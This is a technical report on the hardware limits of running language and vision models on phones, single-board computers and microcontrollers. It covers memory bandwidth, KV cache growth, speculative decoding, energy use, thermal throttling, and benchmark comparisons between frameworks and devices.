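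The 70-billion-parameter model does not fit in memory on any of the phones in these tests. Cai and colleagues used phones with 16 gigabytes of memory, but the operating system and other apps use much of it. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026*, a summary of a review by Vikas Chandra and Raghuraman Krishnamoorthi, reports that phones often have less than 4 gigabytes left for a model. Even the 8-billion-parameter model is too big for that space.

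Software can leave part of a model in permanent storage and load it when needed, but storage is much slower than main memory. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) models a computer whose solid-state drive delivers 8 gigabytes per second and whose main memory delivers 76.8. At the drive's speed, the 70-billion-parameter model would take more than four seconds per token. Loading even a small part of a model from storage slows it considerably. If the 8-billion-parameter model had to read 1 of its 4 gigabytes from the drive for each token, that read alone would take an eighth of a second, and the ceiling would fall from 15 tokens per second to 8. Phone storage is usually slower than this drive.

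### What happens if TOPS doubles

Doubling the arithmetic speed of the Xiaomi's GPU without changing its memory would cut the 3-billion-parameter model's arithmetic time per token from 1.4 milliseconds to 0.7. Reading the weights would still take 25 milliseconds, so the phone could still write at most 40 tokens per second. Even cutting the arithmetic speed to a seventeenth would not change that limit. Doubling the memory bandwidth would raise it to 80. Storing the weights in 2 bits instead of 4 would do the same, if the model still worked well enough.

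Chen and colleagues also ran their software on a phone with the newer Snapdragon 8 Elite, which has a faster GPU and NPU but had the same memory bandwidth in the device they used. Prefill became about 10.5% faster, while decode speed stayed about the same.

Memory bandwidth growth is therefore the relevant trend for the speed gap on phones. Bandwidth on iPhones grows about 10% a year, so the speed at which a model of fixed size generates text doubles about every seven years.

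### Costs that the ceiling leaves out

A phone can fall well below this ceiling for reasons unrelated to bandwidth. The NPU's direct path to main memory is slow, which lowers the ceiling for the 3-billion-parameter model to about 26 tokens per second. Cai and colleagues found a second path that first copies data into a small memory on the NPU. This path could reach 74 gigabytes per second in theory, but only if programmers carefully overlap the copying with the arithmetic.

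Starting work on the NPU also takes time. The CPU has to launch each operation separately, and a round trip between the two takes 20 to 30 microseconds. One decode step involves about 533 operations, many of which need only 1 to 3 microseconds of useful work. If every operation needed its own round trip, this would add 11 to 16 milliseconds per token, which is large compared with the 25 milliseconds for reading weights. Faster arithmetic would not shorten the round trips, but better software can remove much of the delay.

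### How the KV cache grows

The KV cache adds to the bytes read per token, and it grows with the conversation. Llama 3.2-3B, a Meta model suited to phones, has 28 layers, each of which stores 2,048 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, the cache takes about 115 kilobytes per token, or 0.47 gigabytes after 4,096 tokens. Each new token then requires reading about 2 gigabytes instead of 1.5, and the maximum speed falls from 40 tokens per second to 30.

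At about 13,000 tokens the cache is as large as the weights. At 128,000 tokens, a length common for AI agents in data centres, it would need almost 15 gigabytes, nearly all the memory in the phones Cai and colleagues used. Long conversations are therefore difficult on a phone even with a small model. NPU software makes the problem worse by reserving space for a fixed length in advance and processing all of it at every step. When Cai and colleagues raised the reserved length from 16 to 4,096 tokens, decoding slowed by 20% to 24% on two small models, regardless of how many tokens the models wrote.

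Model designers can shrink the cache by storing a compressed version of the keys and values. Kimi K2.6, the trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's estimate of world token supply, does this with multi-head latent attention. Its cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token at 8 bits, less than a third of what Llama 3.2-3B uses at 16 bits. The method roughly triples or quadruples the arithmetic in attention during decode, which is worthwhile when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. Bi and colleagues compared three attention designs in models of about 1.5 billion parameters, and multi-head latent attention came closest to the ridge point on the devices they tested.

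### Mixture-of-experts models

The speed ceiling depends on how many bytes the phone reads from memory per token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its blocks of weights (the experts) for each token, so it can write much faster than an ordinary model of the same total size. At 4 bits per parameter, a 12-billion-parameter model that uses 2 billion parameters per token would take up 6 gigabytes but read only 1 gigabyte per token. At 60 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, its ceiling would be 60 tokens per second, compared with 10 for an ordinary 12-billion-parameter model.

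This works only if all the experts fit in main memory, because the model may choose different ones for the next token. On a phone with 4 gigabytes free, some experts would have to come from storage. If the phone had to fetch a full gigabyte per token at 8 gigabytes per second, it could generate at most 8 tokens per second, slower than the ordinary model running from main memory. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance describes these models as hard to run on devices for this reason. Mixture-of-experts designs reduce the memory bandwidth a model needs but require more memory capacity, which is also limited on phones.

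### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding lets a model produce several tokens each time it reads its weights. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would process a short prompt. The main model keeps the predictions before the first mistake and supplies the next token itself.

The 8-billion-parameter model can be paired with a draft model of 0.5 billion parameters, which occupies 0.25 gigabytes. The phone reads the draft model four times to guess four tokens, a total of 1 gigabyte, then reads the main model's 4 gigabytes once to check them. If two of the four guesses are right on average, the phone gets three tokens for every 5 gigabytes it reads. That is 1.7 gigabytes per token instead of 4, which raises the ceiling 2.4 times, from 15 tokens per second to 36. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance reports speedups of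 2 to 3 times in practice.

Checking several tokens at once also multiplies the arithmetic, and phones have less computing capacity to spare than data-centre chips. *Lever* (2026), a study of speculative decoding on smartphones, gives this limited capacity for parallel work as one reason the gain is smaller on phones. On the Xiaomi's CPU, Cai and colleagues measured prefill at 55 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model, so checking five tokens takes about 90 milliseconds, longer than the 67 milliseconds needed to read the 8-billion-parameter model's weights. The gain in the example then falls from 2.4 to a little under 2. The draft model also needs memory that a phone may not have, and if most of its guesses are wrong, the phone wastes the extra work.

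### Why a data centre escapes much of this

Data-centre chips have far more memory bandwidth than phones, and a Blackwell chip can have more than a hundred times as much. Data centres also have many people using the same model at once, so a chip can read the weights once and apply them to one token for each user in a group, called a batch. Each extra user adds arithmetic and another KV cache to read, but the chip doesn't have to read the weights again.

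Epoch AI worked through an example with a rack of 72 Blackwell chips serving Kimi K2.6. The weights take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, and the rack's combined bandwidth is 576 terabytes per second, so one reading takes 0.87 milliseconds. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. While decode is waiting for memory, the rack uses its idle arithmetic units for the prefill of the next batch, a technique called chunked prefill. For a batch of B users, the time to write all the answers in milliseconds is then

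the longer of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

The first expression is the time spent on arithmetic. The second is the time spent on memory traffic, which is 869 milliseconds to read the weights 1,000 times plus about half a millisecond per user for the KV cache. The two times are equal at about 870 users. One user's answer takes 869 milliseconds and 870 users' answers take about 1,300, so the rack produces 870 times as much text in 1.5 times as long. Beyond that point, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users slows everyone down without increasing the rack's output per second.

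When the rack serves 870 users at once, they share each read of the weights, so the rack moves 0.57 gigabytes of weights and about 0.28 gigabytes of KV cache per token. The total is about 0.85 gigabytes per token for a model with a trillion parameters. A phone moves 1.5 gigabytes per token for a model with 3 billion parameters, because it reads the weights for a single user.

Longer prompts reduce the advantage because the amount of arithmetic in attention grows with the square of the prompt length. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the balance point falls from about 870 users to 130.

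Speculative decoding also helps data centres, but only while memory is the limit. Epoch AI estimates that it triples decode speed for a batch of fixed size, but raises total output by a factor of only 1.6 to 2 because it doesn't speed up prefill.

These numbers are idealised, so Epoch AI adjusted its model to match 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier version with apparently the same basic design. The best fit assumes that chips achieve 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and adds a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Before the adjustment, the model overestimated speeds by a factor of five on average, though by less for the fastest runs. The adjustment cut the estimate for a full rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

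The low bandwidth figure includes time that chips spend exchanging data, which the model does not treat separately. A phone has no such traffic, which may be why Chen and colleagues reached 96% of the available bandwidth on theirs. The balance point of 870 users comes from the unadjusted model. The adjustment reduces bandwidth more than arithmetic, so a real rack probably needs more users before arithmetic becomes the limit. The full-rack estimate is also somewhat uncertain because most of the runs used far fewer than 72 chips.

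A phone could use batching in one situation, when it writes several candidate answers to the same question and picks the best. Each read of the weights would serve all the candidates. Writing eight at once would raise the intensity of decode from 4 to about 32, still below the ridge point of the Xiaomi's GPU, so the extra text would add little time. Edge AI and Vision Alliance reports that Llama 3.2-1B can beat the 8-billion-parameter version when it searches through many attempts in a similar way. Batching would not make any single answer finish sooner.

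### The energy cost of reading memory

Moving data also uses far more energy than calculating with it. The most widely cited figures are those the engineer Mark Horowitz published in 2014 for chips on a 45-nanometre process. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) reports them as 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a floating-point operation and 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from main memory.

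Arithmetic has become cheaper since then, and newer estimates for memory vary.

| Source | Arithmetic | Reading main memory, per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz (2014) | 0.4–3.7 pJ per operation | 20–40 pJ |
| *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) | 0.15 pJ per 16-bit operation | about 5 pJ |
| *LLM Inference in a Flash!* | 0.1 pJ per 8-bit multiply-add | 7 pJ |

*Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* gives a much higher modern figure for ordinary memory, about 1,300 picojoules per 64 bits, or 20 per bit, and concludes that the energy required has barely fallen. The stacked memory in data-centre chips uses less. *RPU* (2026) cites 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3e, a recent type. By all these estimates, fetching a weight takes far more energy than computing with it. At 7 picojoules per bit, for example, fetching a 4-bit weight takes 28 picojoules, roughly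 100 to 300 times as much as the multiplication and addition that use it.

For the 3-billion-parameter model, reading the weights takes about 84 millijoules per token at that rate. Generating 40 tokens per second therefore requires 3.4 watts for memory alone, about a third of a phone's maximum of 10 to 12 watts. A larger model uses the same memory power but generates tokens more slowly, because the memory is equally busy. Phone memory may need somewhat less energy per bit than the computer memory in this estimate, but its power use would still be proportional to bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth without reducing the energy per bit would double the memory power to nearly 7 watts, in a device with no fan.

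## Speed, heat and battery use measured on phones and embedded boards

The maximum speeds in the previous section assume that software uses all of a phone's memory bandwidth and that the phone stays cool. Speeds measured on real devices are usually lower. The difference in speed between two programs on the same chip can also be larger than the difference between one chip generation and the next.

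### Five frameworks on four phones

A framework is software that loads a language model and divides its arithmetic among a phone's processors. Cai and colleagues compared five frameworks: the open-source llama.cpp, Alibaba's MNN, Qualcomm's GENIE, and two smaller projects, MLLM and MLC-LLM. They used four phones with Qualcomm Snapdragon chips from 2023 to 2025 and five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits per parameter. Before each test they cooled the phone's battery below 28 °C, switched the screen off and put the phone in airplane mode.

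The table gives their results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a OnePlus 15, with a 256-token prompt and a 256-token answer. The energy figures cover the phone's whole main chip but not the screen.

| Processor and framework | Prefill, tokens/s | Decode, tokens/s | Decode energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, llama.cpp | 300 | 56 | 97 mJ |
| GPU, llama.cpp | 755 | 50 | 140 mJ |
| NPU, GENIE | 1,464 | 23 | 320 mJ |
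| NPU, MNN | 701 | 10 | 250 mJ |
| NPU, llama.cpp | 115 | 33 | 160 mJ |
| NPU, MLLM | 967 | 34 | 87 mJ |

With GENIE, the NPU read the prompt about five times as fast as the CPU but wrote the answer less than half as fast. At these speeds, the request takes about 5.5 seconds on the CPU and 11 seconds on the NPU. Using the NPU for the prompt and the CPU for the answer would save only 0.7 seconds over the CPU alone. The NPU helps much more with longer prompts. If the speeds held for a 4,000-token document, the CPU would take 13 seconds to read it and the NPU less than 3.

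GENIE's prefill was more than 12 times as fast as llama.cpp's on the same NPU. Qualcomm's NPU has a matrix unit, which multiplies whole blocks of numbers, and a vector unit for more general work. On a Xiaomi 15, the matrix unit is 24 times as fast as the vector unit with 16-bit numbers. But llama.cpp used only the vector unit, partly because Qualcomm does not publish the matrix unit's instructions. Hao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones*, had to work them out from Qualcomm's compiled libraries.

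MNN calls the same Qualcomm library as GENIE but leaves the attention step on the CPU. The phone therefore has to pass data between the two processors and rearrange it in memory in every layer, and prefill runs at about half GENIE's speed.

### Speed that costs accuracy

MLLM was the fastest NPU framework at decode in the table and used the least energy. It stores the intermediate results passed between layers as 16-bit integers, which suit the NPU better than floating-point numbers. GENIE can do the same, and on two Llama models this made its decode 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast and cut its energy per token by 54% to 67%.

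Using whole numbers makes the models less accurate. Cai and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. GENIE's perplexity rose by 4.7% on the 3-billion-parameter Llama and by 20.7% on the 1-billion-parameter one.

A moderate rise in perplexity can come with a large loss of ability. Hao and colleagues compared two 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2-1B. One, made for Qualcomm's software, uses a single scaling factor for each channel of weights, while the other uses a separate factor for each small group of weights. The Qualcomm version had 49% higher perplexity and solved 3.4% of a set of school maths problems, against 32.6% for the other version.

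A benchmark that reports only tokens per second can miss faults that ruin a model's output. Qwen 2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini ran at normal-looking speeds on llama.cpp's NPU path, but their perplexity exceeded 1,000, so their output was useless. Cai and colleagues traced a fault to code that read the wrong part of memory.

### One chip, several speeds

The Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, a flagship phone chip from 2023, appears in several studies, so comparing their results shows how much speed depends on software. The table gives decode speeds for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Tummalapalli and colleagues measured the first speed on a Galaxy S24 Ultra, as a mean over 20 runs, and Cai and colleagues measured the others on a Xiaomi 14.

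| Phone | Framework | Processor | Tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | MLC-LLM | GPU | 10.8 |
| Xiaomi 14 | llama.cpp | NPU | 13.8 |
| Xiaomi 14 | MLC-LLM | GPU | 16.8 |
| Xiaomi 14 | llama.cpp | GPU | 31.8 |
| Xiaomi 14 | llama.cpp | CPU | 34.5 |
| Xiaomi 14 | MNN | CPU | 45.7 |

The fastest result is four times the slowest and close to the limit set by memory bandwidth. Chen and colleagues measured a bandwidth of 40 to 45 gigabytes per second on this chip, which limits the CPU to 53 to 60 tokens per second with a model of this size. MNN was hardly faster on newer chips, generating 42 to 50 tokens per second on the CPUs of the three later phones.

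The chip's rating is a poor guide to these speeds. Tummalapalli and colleagues list its NPU at 45 trillion operations per second (TOPS), but Hao and colleagues measured 12 trillion 16-bit operations per second on it, using large matrices that were already in the NPU's own fast memory.

Real models use less than that, and the share varies by stage. On the Xiaomi 15, GENIE's prefill ran at 1,219 tokens per second. At 3 billion FLOPs per token, that is 3.7 trillion operations per second, or 46% of the NPU's measured 16-bit peak. Its decode ran at 20.7 tokens per second, or 0.8% of the peak.

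The difference between rated and delivered speed is even larger on the Hailo-10H, an accelerator for small computers rated at 40 TOPS. Tummalapalli and colleagues attached one to a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, and ran Qwen 2.5 1.5B at 6.9 tokens per second, which uses about 0.05% of the rated compute. They blamed the accelerator's memory bandwidth and noted that Hailo's own figure was almost the same.

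In *Seeing at the Edge*, Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2-1.5B, an earlier model of the same size, at 22.3 tokens per second on the same board and accelerator. They used a newer version of Hailo's software and a different conversion of the model. Memory bandwidth therefore probably didn't limit the first test to 6.9 tokens per second.

### Energy on CPUs and NPUs

Measurements are mixed on whether NPUs are the efficient way to run AI, as phone makers claim. Li, Qi and Chen (2026), in *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster*, ran four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in llama.cpp on a Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 phone and moved more and more layers from the CPU to the NPU. With Llama 3.2-3B, moving every layer to the NPU raised battery drain by 22% for a prompt of about 320 tokens, 32% for 640 and 51% for 1,280.

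They timed each operation separately to find out why. During prefill, the NPU took 1.27 to 1.62 times as long as the CPU for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work. During decode, it did these multiplications about 1.6 times as fast as the CPU, but the whole stage sped up by only 5% to 20%. Calling the NPU for a small operation, such as an addition, took 8 to 22 times as long as the operation itself. The NPU software also could not run the attention step, so the CPU ran it.

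Battery drain grows with prompt length, which fits this account, because longer prompts mean more time in the stage that llama.cpp runs poorly on the NPU. The 51% figure therefore applies to one version of llama.cpp, not to NPUs in general. With GENIE on the OnePlus 15, Cai and colleagues found that the NPU used 5.6 millijoules per prompt token, compared with 15 millijoules for llama.cpp on the CPU.

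For ordinary chat, though, the NPU used more energy than the CPU. A request with 256 input tokens and 256 output tokens would take about 83 joules with GENIE on the NPU and 29 on the CPU, because generating the output accounts for most of the total. GENIE would save energy only when a long prompt produces a short answer.

The two studies' results also differ on decode speed for the same 3-billion-parameter model on the same chip and framework. Li and colleagues found the NPU slightly faster than the CPU, while Cai and colleagues measured 3.9 tokens per second on the NPU and 17.1 on the CPU. The studies used different versions of llama.cpp and different CPU settings, and neither shows which caused the difference.

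On the Raspberry Pi, the Hailo-10H accelerator clearly saved energy, using 425 millijoules per token where the CPU used 1,156. Liao and colleagues measured power at the board's supply, so these figures cover the whole board. The Pi's CPU, which generated 8.1 tokens per second, is far slower than a flagship phone's, so it is easier for an accelerator to beat.

Tummalapalli and colleagues reported that the slower Hailo setup used only 271 millijoules per token, with the board and accelerator together drawing 1.87 watts. The total draw must be higher, because they list the same board at about 3.5 watts when idle. Liao and colleagues measured about 6 watts. The claim that the Hailo-10H matches a laptop GPU in energy per token relies on the 1.87-watt figure and is probably wrong.

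### Savings from better settings

Much of the energy that phones use to run language models is due to default settings. While the NPU works, the CPU still has to send it instructions and check for results, and the phone often runs the CPU faster than this requires. Cai and colleagues lowered the CPU's clock frequency during NPU inference and cut energy per token by up to 39.7% during decode and up to 23.7% during prefill.

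How the two processors wait for each other matters as much. Checking for results every 5 to 20 microseconds instead of every 10,000 saved 31% to 38% of the energy, because the NPU could stop sooner. Changing how long the NPU waits before sleeping saved 45% to 51% and slowed inference by less than 1% at worst.

These savings overlap. Cai and colleagues estimated that all three changes together would cut energy by about 53% and slow decode by 14%. They calculated this from measured speeds and energy per token, without running the full workloads. They used phones with administrator access unlocked, and without that access an ordinary app could not make all of these changes.

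### What heat does over repeated runs

Unlike Cai and colleagues, who kept their phones cool, Tummalapalli and colleagues let their devices heat up. They used Qwen 2.5 1.5B at 4 bits to generate the same long essay 20 times on each of four devices, with a one-second pause between runs, in a room at about 22 °C. The iPhone app used the GPU because its framework does not support Apple's NPU.

| Device | Fastest run, tokens/s | Slowest run, tokens/s | Drop |
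|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 40.5 | 23.4 | 42% |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | 12.2 | 9.6 | 22% |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | 6.92 | 6.91 | 0.2% |
| Laptop with Nvidia RTX 4050, on battery | 138.9 | 128.7 | 7% |

Most of the iPhone's slowdown came early. It averaged 36.8 tokens per second over the first two runs, which together took about 45 seconds, then about 25 through run 16. For the last four runs it settled at 23.7. Even then it was about twice as fast as the Samsung phone at its best.

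The Samsung phone slowed less, but under easier conditions. The researchers kept its screen off and fed it the prompt in small pieces, because in earlier tests the operating system had cut the GPU to its lowest frequency. With these settings, the phone took 91 seconds to read a 258-token prompt, or fewer than 3 tokens per second. Cai and colleagues measured 142 tokens per second with the same framework and chip, so the slow reading must come from the software and its settings.

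The 20 runs used 5% of the iPhone's battery and 7% of the Samsung phone's. Tummalapalli and colleagues tested one unit of each device with one prompt, so the exact percentages may not hold for other phones of the same model.

Other tests found similar or larger losses. In *HybridInfer* (2026), a study of when a phone should send questions to a server, Llama 3.2-3B ran at 14 to 24 tokens per second on a cool phone's GPU and 4 to 13 on a hot one. The app also crashed, or the system shut it down, after about 4 to 12 questions in a row. Heat was only part of the cause of these failures, since they also occurred on a cool phone and the crash logs pointed to the framework and the GPU's driver.

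Running a model more slowly can let a device generate more text before it gets too hot. *EnerInfer* (2026) describes a system that adjusts the clock frequencies of the NPU and memory. In its test, Qwen 2.5 1.5B ran without a break on a device whose case was already at 37 °C. At the default frequencies, the device generated 690 tokens in 40 seconds before reaching its temperature limit. At the most energy-efficient setting that was still fast enough for users, it generated 1,784 tokens in 165 seconds, though its average speed fell from about 17 tokens per second to 11. *ThermE* (2026) reports that the built-in controls on edge chips, by contrast, act only after the chip has used up most of its room to heat up.

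A phone recovers quickly when idle, but training loads the chip without pause. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, the phone ran about 1.4 times slower after 45 minutes of training.

In this 2026 study, the iPhone's speed returned within about six minutes of rest, although its own heat indicator took 26 minutes to return to normal. Someone who reads each answer before asking the next question will therefore often get close to the speed of a cool phone, while an AI agent that works through many steps without a pause will get the slower speed of a hot one.

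A fan reduces throttling but does not always prevent it. Liao and colleagues ran 30-minute sessions on a Raspberry Pi 5 with the official fan. When the CPU did the work, the chip reached 83 to 85 °C, began to throttle after 14 to 17 minutes and ended about 24% slower. With the Hailo-10H doing the work, it stayed near 54 °C and kept its speed.

### Competition with other apps

A phone's processors share one main memory, so a language model can slow down whatever else the phone is doing. Xin, Shi and colleagues measured this on a OnePlus 13 in *Inference in the Shadows* (2026) by running Llama 3.1-8B on the NPU in the background while a script swiped through 25 popular apps, one at a time.

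The share of screen frames that stuttered rose by 153% overall and to nearly 18 times its normal level in Discord. The language model lost less than 2% of its speed. Scores on standard CPU and GPU benchmarks fell by 37% to 50%, to the level of phones two to three years older.

The CPU spent 3.8 times as long as before waiting for main memory. Several other possible causes were ruled out, because the CPU and GPU were no busier than before, their clock frequencies had not dropped, and the shared caches missed about as often as usual.

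They traced this to how the chip shares memory access. Designers gave the NPU top priority because it used to work mostly on camera video, where a late frame is lost. A language model running on the NPU gets the same priority even when nobody is waiting for its answer. The control that adjusts memory speed takes about 64 milliseconds to react, while a fast screen needs a new frame every 8.3 milliseconds.

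To limit stutter in apps running alongside a language model, Sereno builds on speculative decoding and splits the draft model's work into pieces that each take less than a millisecond. A slow piece means the memory is busy, so Sereno drops the rest of the draft and lets the app go first. Across 30 apps, 6.2% of frames stuttered with Sereno, compared with 4.9% with no language model running. It also generated 26% more tokens per second than PowerServe, the NPU framework it is built on.

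The speedup comes from speculative decoding itself. Without Sereno's limits, speculative decoding ran at 19.8 tokens per second in social media apps instead of 16.0, but 15.4% of frames stuttered instead of 8.1%. Sereno also needs 0.86 gigabytes of extra memory, mostly for the draft model. The test phone had 24 gigabytes of memory.

Swiping constantly while the model writes without pause is a harsh test. When the model ran in bursts alongside light apps, only 1.6% to 2.5% of frames stuttered even without Sereno, and Sereno roughly halved that share.

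### Putting idle arithmetic to work

Qualcomm's matrix unit multiplies tiles of 32 by 32 numbers, but during decode a single token fills only one of the 32 rows. Hao and colleagues filled more of the rows by generating several answers to the same question in parallel. They then scored the answers with a second model and kept the best.

In tests with maths problems on three OnePlus phones, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with eight attempts per problem was about as accurate as the 3-billion-parameter version with one attempt, and it used less energy for decoding. With more attempts, the smaller model was more accurate than the larger one. The phone drew less than 5 watts.

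The comparison favours the small model because the reported figures cover decoding and appear to leave out the scoring model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Keeping the scoring model in memory alongside the small one would use up most of the space saved by avoiding the larger model. The method also needs a reliable way to recognise a good answer, which is easier in maths than in letter writing.

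The software also limited the gain. The last step, which turns the network's output into a score for every possible token, ran on the CPU because the NPU can address only a limited amount of memory. With 16 attempts, that step took about half the time or more.

### Cameras and small boards

*A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) collects published speeds of image networks on devices from microcontrollers to boards that draw up to 25 watts. Many cameras deliver 30 frames per second, so that is a reasonable threshold for real-time processing.

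The table shows frames per second for object detection, in which a network finds and labels the objects in a picture. SSD-MobileNetV1 is an older, lightweight detector. YOLOv8n is the smallest model in a newer family, and YOLOv8m is a medium-sized one.

| Device | SSD-MobileNetV1 | YOLOv8n | YOLOv8m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano, a board with an Nvidia GPU | 45 | 62 | 20 |
| Jetson Nano, its older and slower relative | 19 | 10 | 2 |
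| Raspberry Pi 5 with Google's Coral accelerator | 100 | 48 | 10 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-8 accelerator | 11 | 13 | 4 |

The Orin Nano and the Coral setup run small detectors in real time, but no device in the table runs the medium one at 30 frames per second. The Coral setup's YOLO speeds would be lower at the image size used on the other three, because its images had a quarter as many pixels. Recognising the main object in a picture is easier than detection, and even the older Jetson Nano runs ResNet-50 at 35 frames per second.

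The Hailo-8 has the largest gap between advertised and measured speed. Its maker reports 1,036 frames per second for YOLOv8n with a desktop Intel processor, about 80 times the 13 measured on the Raspberry Pi. At the maker's rate, the accelerator takes about a millisecond per frame, but each frame took 76 milliseconds on the Pi. Almost all of that time must have gone to other steps, such as preparing the image, moving it to the accelerator and sorting the results on the Pi's slow CPU. Le and colleagues did not run the tests themselves, so differences in method may also explain part of the gap.

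Small boards can also run models that answer questions about a photo, though not in real time. Liao and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-2B on the Raspberry Pi with the Hailo-10H, and an average answer took 9.7 seconds. For a 120-token answer, adding an image used 3.5 to 10 joules, depending on its size, while generating the answer used about 43. The model answered 60% of 25 factual questions correctly.

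### Microcontrollers

Working memory is the first obstacle on a microcontroller. MobileNetV2 needs 1.7 megabytes for its intermediate results even with 8-bit numbers, but a typical microcontroller has only 320 kilobytes. Designers therefore shrink the network and the input image.

On an STM32H743, a fast microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of working memory, the smallest version of a network called MCUNet takes 25 milliseconds per image. That is fast enough for real time, but the images are only 48 pixels wide and the network labels 40% of them correctly. A larger version labels 68% correctly but takes 463 milliseconds.

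Object detection is much harder. The fastest detectors take 100 to 660 milliseconds per image, depending on the chip, and score 7 to 17 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure. More accurate detectors score 35 to 41 but take 1.3 to 12.8 seconds. A microcontroller can detect that something has appeared in front of a camera, but it cannot track moving objects accurately.

Software matters even more on microcontrollers than on phones. TinyEngine, which generates code specific to each network, ran the same networks on the same chip 20 to 24 times as fast as TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers, a widely used general-purpose framework. The smallest MCUNet took 25 milliseconds with TinyEngine and 596 with the general-purpose framework, and the version with 68% accuracy ran out of memory with the latter.

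## The devices people use

Most of the phones in the tests above were flagship models from 2023 or later. Most people own cheaper or older phones, and a developer who wants to reach everyone must support those too. Engineers at Facebook and Samsung published surveys of this wider range of phones in 2019 and 2021. Both surveys predate today's chatbots and their figures are out of date, but they show how long old hardware stays in use, which specification sheets don't.

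### A billion phones in 2018

Facebook's apps ran neural networks on more than a billion devices, according to *Machine Learning at Facebook* (Wu, Brooks and colleagues, 2019). About three quarters of the devices ran Android, and across all of them there were over 2,000 different main chips. The most common chip was in fewer than 4% of devices, and the 50 most common were in only 65%.

About 72% of the devices used CPU cores designed more than six years earlier, and one design, Arm's Cortex-A53, accounted for almost half. This was partly because people kept their phones for a long time. But makers of cheap phones also continued to buy old designs, so even many phones on sale within the previous year or two had old cores.

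Trend lines usually follow new chips by release date, so they don't show the speed of the older phones people still use. If phone chips get 1.4 times faster each year, a phone with a six-year-old chip design is about 7.5 times slower than a current one. Peak speeds could also differ by more than a factor of ten among chips released in the same year.

Phone GPUs offered little help because, on the median Android device, the GPU's peak speed was no higher than the CPU's. Only 11% of phones had a GPU at least three times as fast as the CPU. Programming the GPU was also risky, since 1% of devices crashed when an app tried to load OpenCL, a common library for GPU programming. That would be about 7.5 million of the roughly 750 million Android devices.

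Facebook ran nearly all its Android networks on the CPU. On iPhones, where the GPU was three to four times as fast as the CPU and the software was more uniform, it ran many of them on the GPU. It also used a specialised processor in its Oculus virtual reality headsets, whose hardware it controlled. That processor ran five networks 1.9 times as fast as the CPU on average. In one long test, the CPU overheated and slowed to 10 frames per second, but the headset needed at least 30.

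These choices reflect engineering effort as much as the chips themselves. Wu and colleagues wrote that porting networks to thousands of different chips would not have been worth the effort. Their sample covers only people who used Facebook's apps, so it contains few phones from mainland China, where the government blocks the service.

### Speed in the field

Facebook also found that speed varies widely between phones of the same model, a variation that a laboratory can hardly reproduce. In the company's test laboratory, repeated runs of a network usually differed by less than 5%. In the field, the slowest layer of one important network took 2.02 milliseconds on average on iPhones with the A11 chip, with a standard deviation of 1.92 milliseconds.

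Wu and colleagues attributed this to other apps running at the same time, warm surroundings, ageing batteries and small differences between chips of the same type. They could not separate these causes, because their data included how long a layer took but not what else the phone was doing. Laboratory tests, such as those in the previous section, can isolate a cause such as heat, but they cannot show how often it affects users.

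The average phone's speed is a poor target for developers, because a network that has to finish in time on 95% of phones must be smaller than the largest one the average phone could run in time.

### What Android apps contained in 2021

In April 2021, for *Smart at what cost?* (2021), Almeida, Laskaridis and colleagues downloaded 16,653 of the most popular free Android apps and searched their files for neural networks. They could extract 1,666 networks, which came from only 342 apps (2.1%). A similar search in February 2020 had found 821 networks.

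Only 318 of the 1,666 networks were distinct. Developers mostly put small ready-made networks, such as MobileNet and its relatives, into their apps with little or no change. About 90% of the networks handled images, for tasks such as finding a face or reading a bank card. Only 17 handled text, and nine of those suggested the next word as the user typed.

The computation needed by the most accurate image network doubled in less than a year on average between 2012 and 2021, but app developers were still using designs from 2017 and 2018. More than a tenth of the networks in their apps used Caffe, a format its makers had replaced in 2017.

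Developers also made little effort to fit networks to particular phones. Almeida and colleagues repeated the download while posing as a phone three years older and got the same networks. None of the networks in the main format showed signs of pruning, and only a fifth stored their weights in 8 bits. A larger group of 524 apps used AI services in Google's or Amazon's data centres, so their developers didn't have to fit networks to phones.

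The researchers then timed the networks on three Samsung phones. The cheapest, the A20, was 3.4 times slower than the flagship, and the mid-range A70 was 1.5 times slower. Across three generations of Qualcomm's best chips, sold in phones from 2018 to 2021, the average time per run fell from 76 milliseconds to 35, a speedup of about 1.3 times a year.

Energy efficiency hardly improved. The median number of operations per joule rose from 730 million to 873 million over those three generations, or about 6% a year. The earlier comparison of growth rates assumed 40% a year for phones, based on data-centre chips. At 6%, demand from the best image networks would have outgrown phone hardware by a factor of 2.1 a year instead of 1.6, and demand from large language models would have grown slightly faster than hardware instead of slightly slower.

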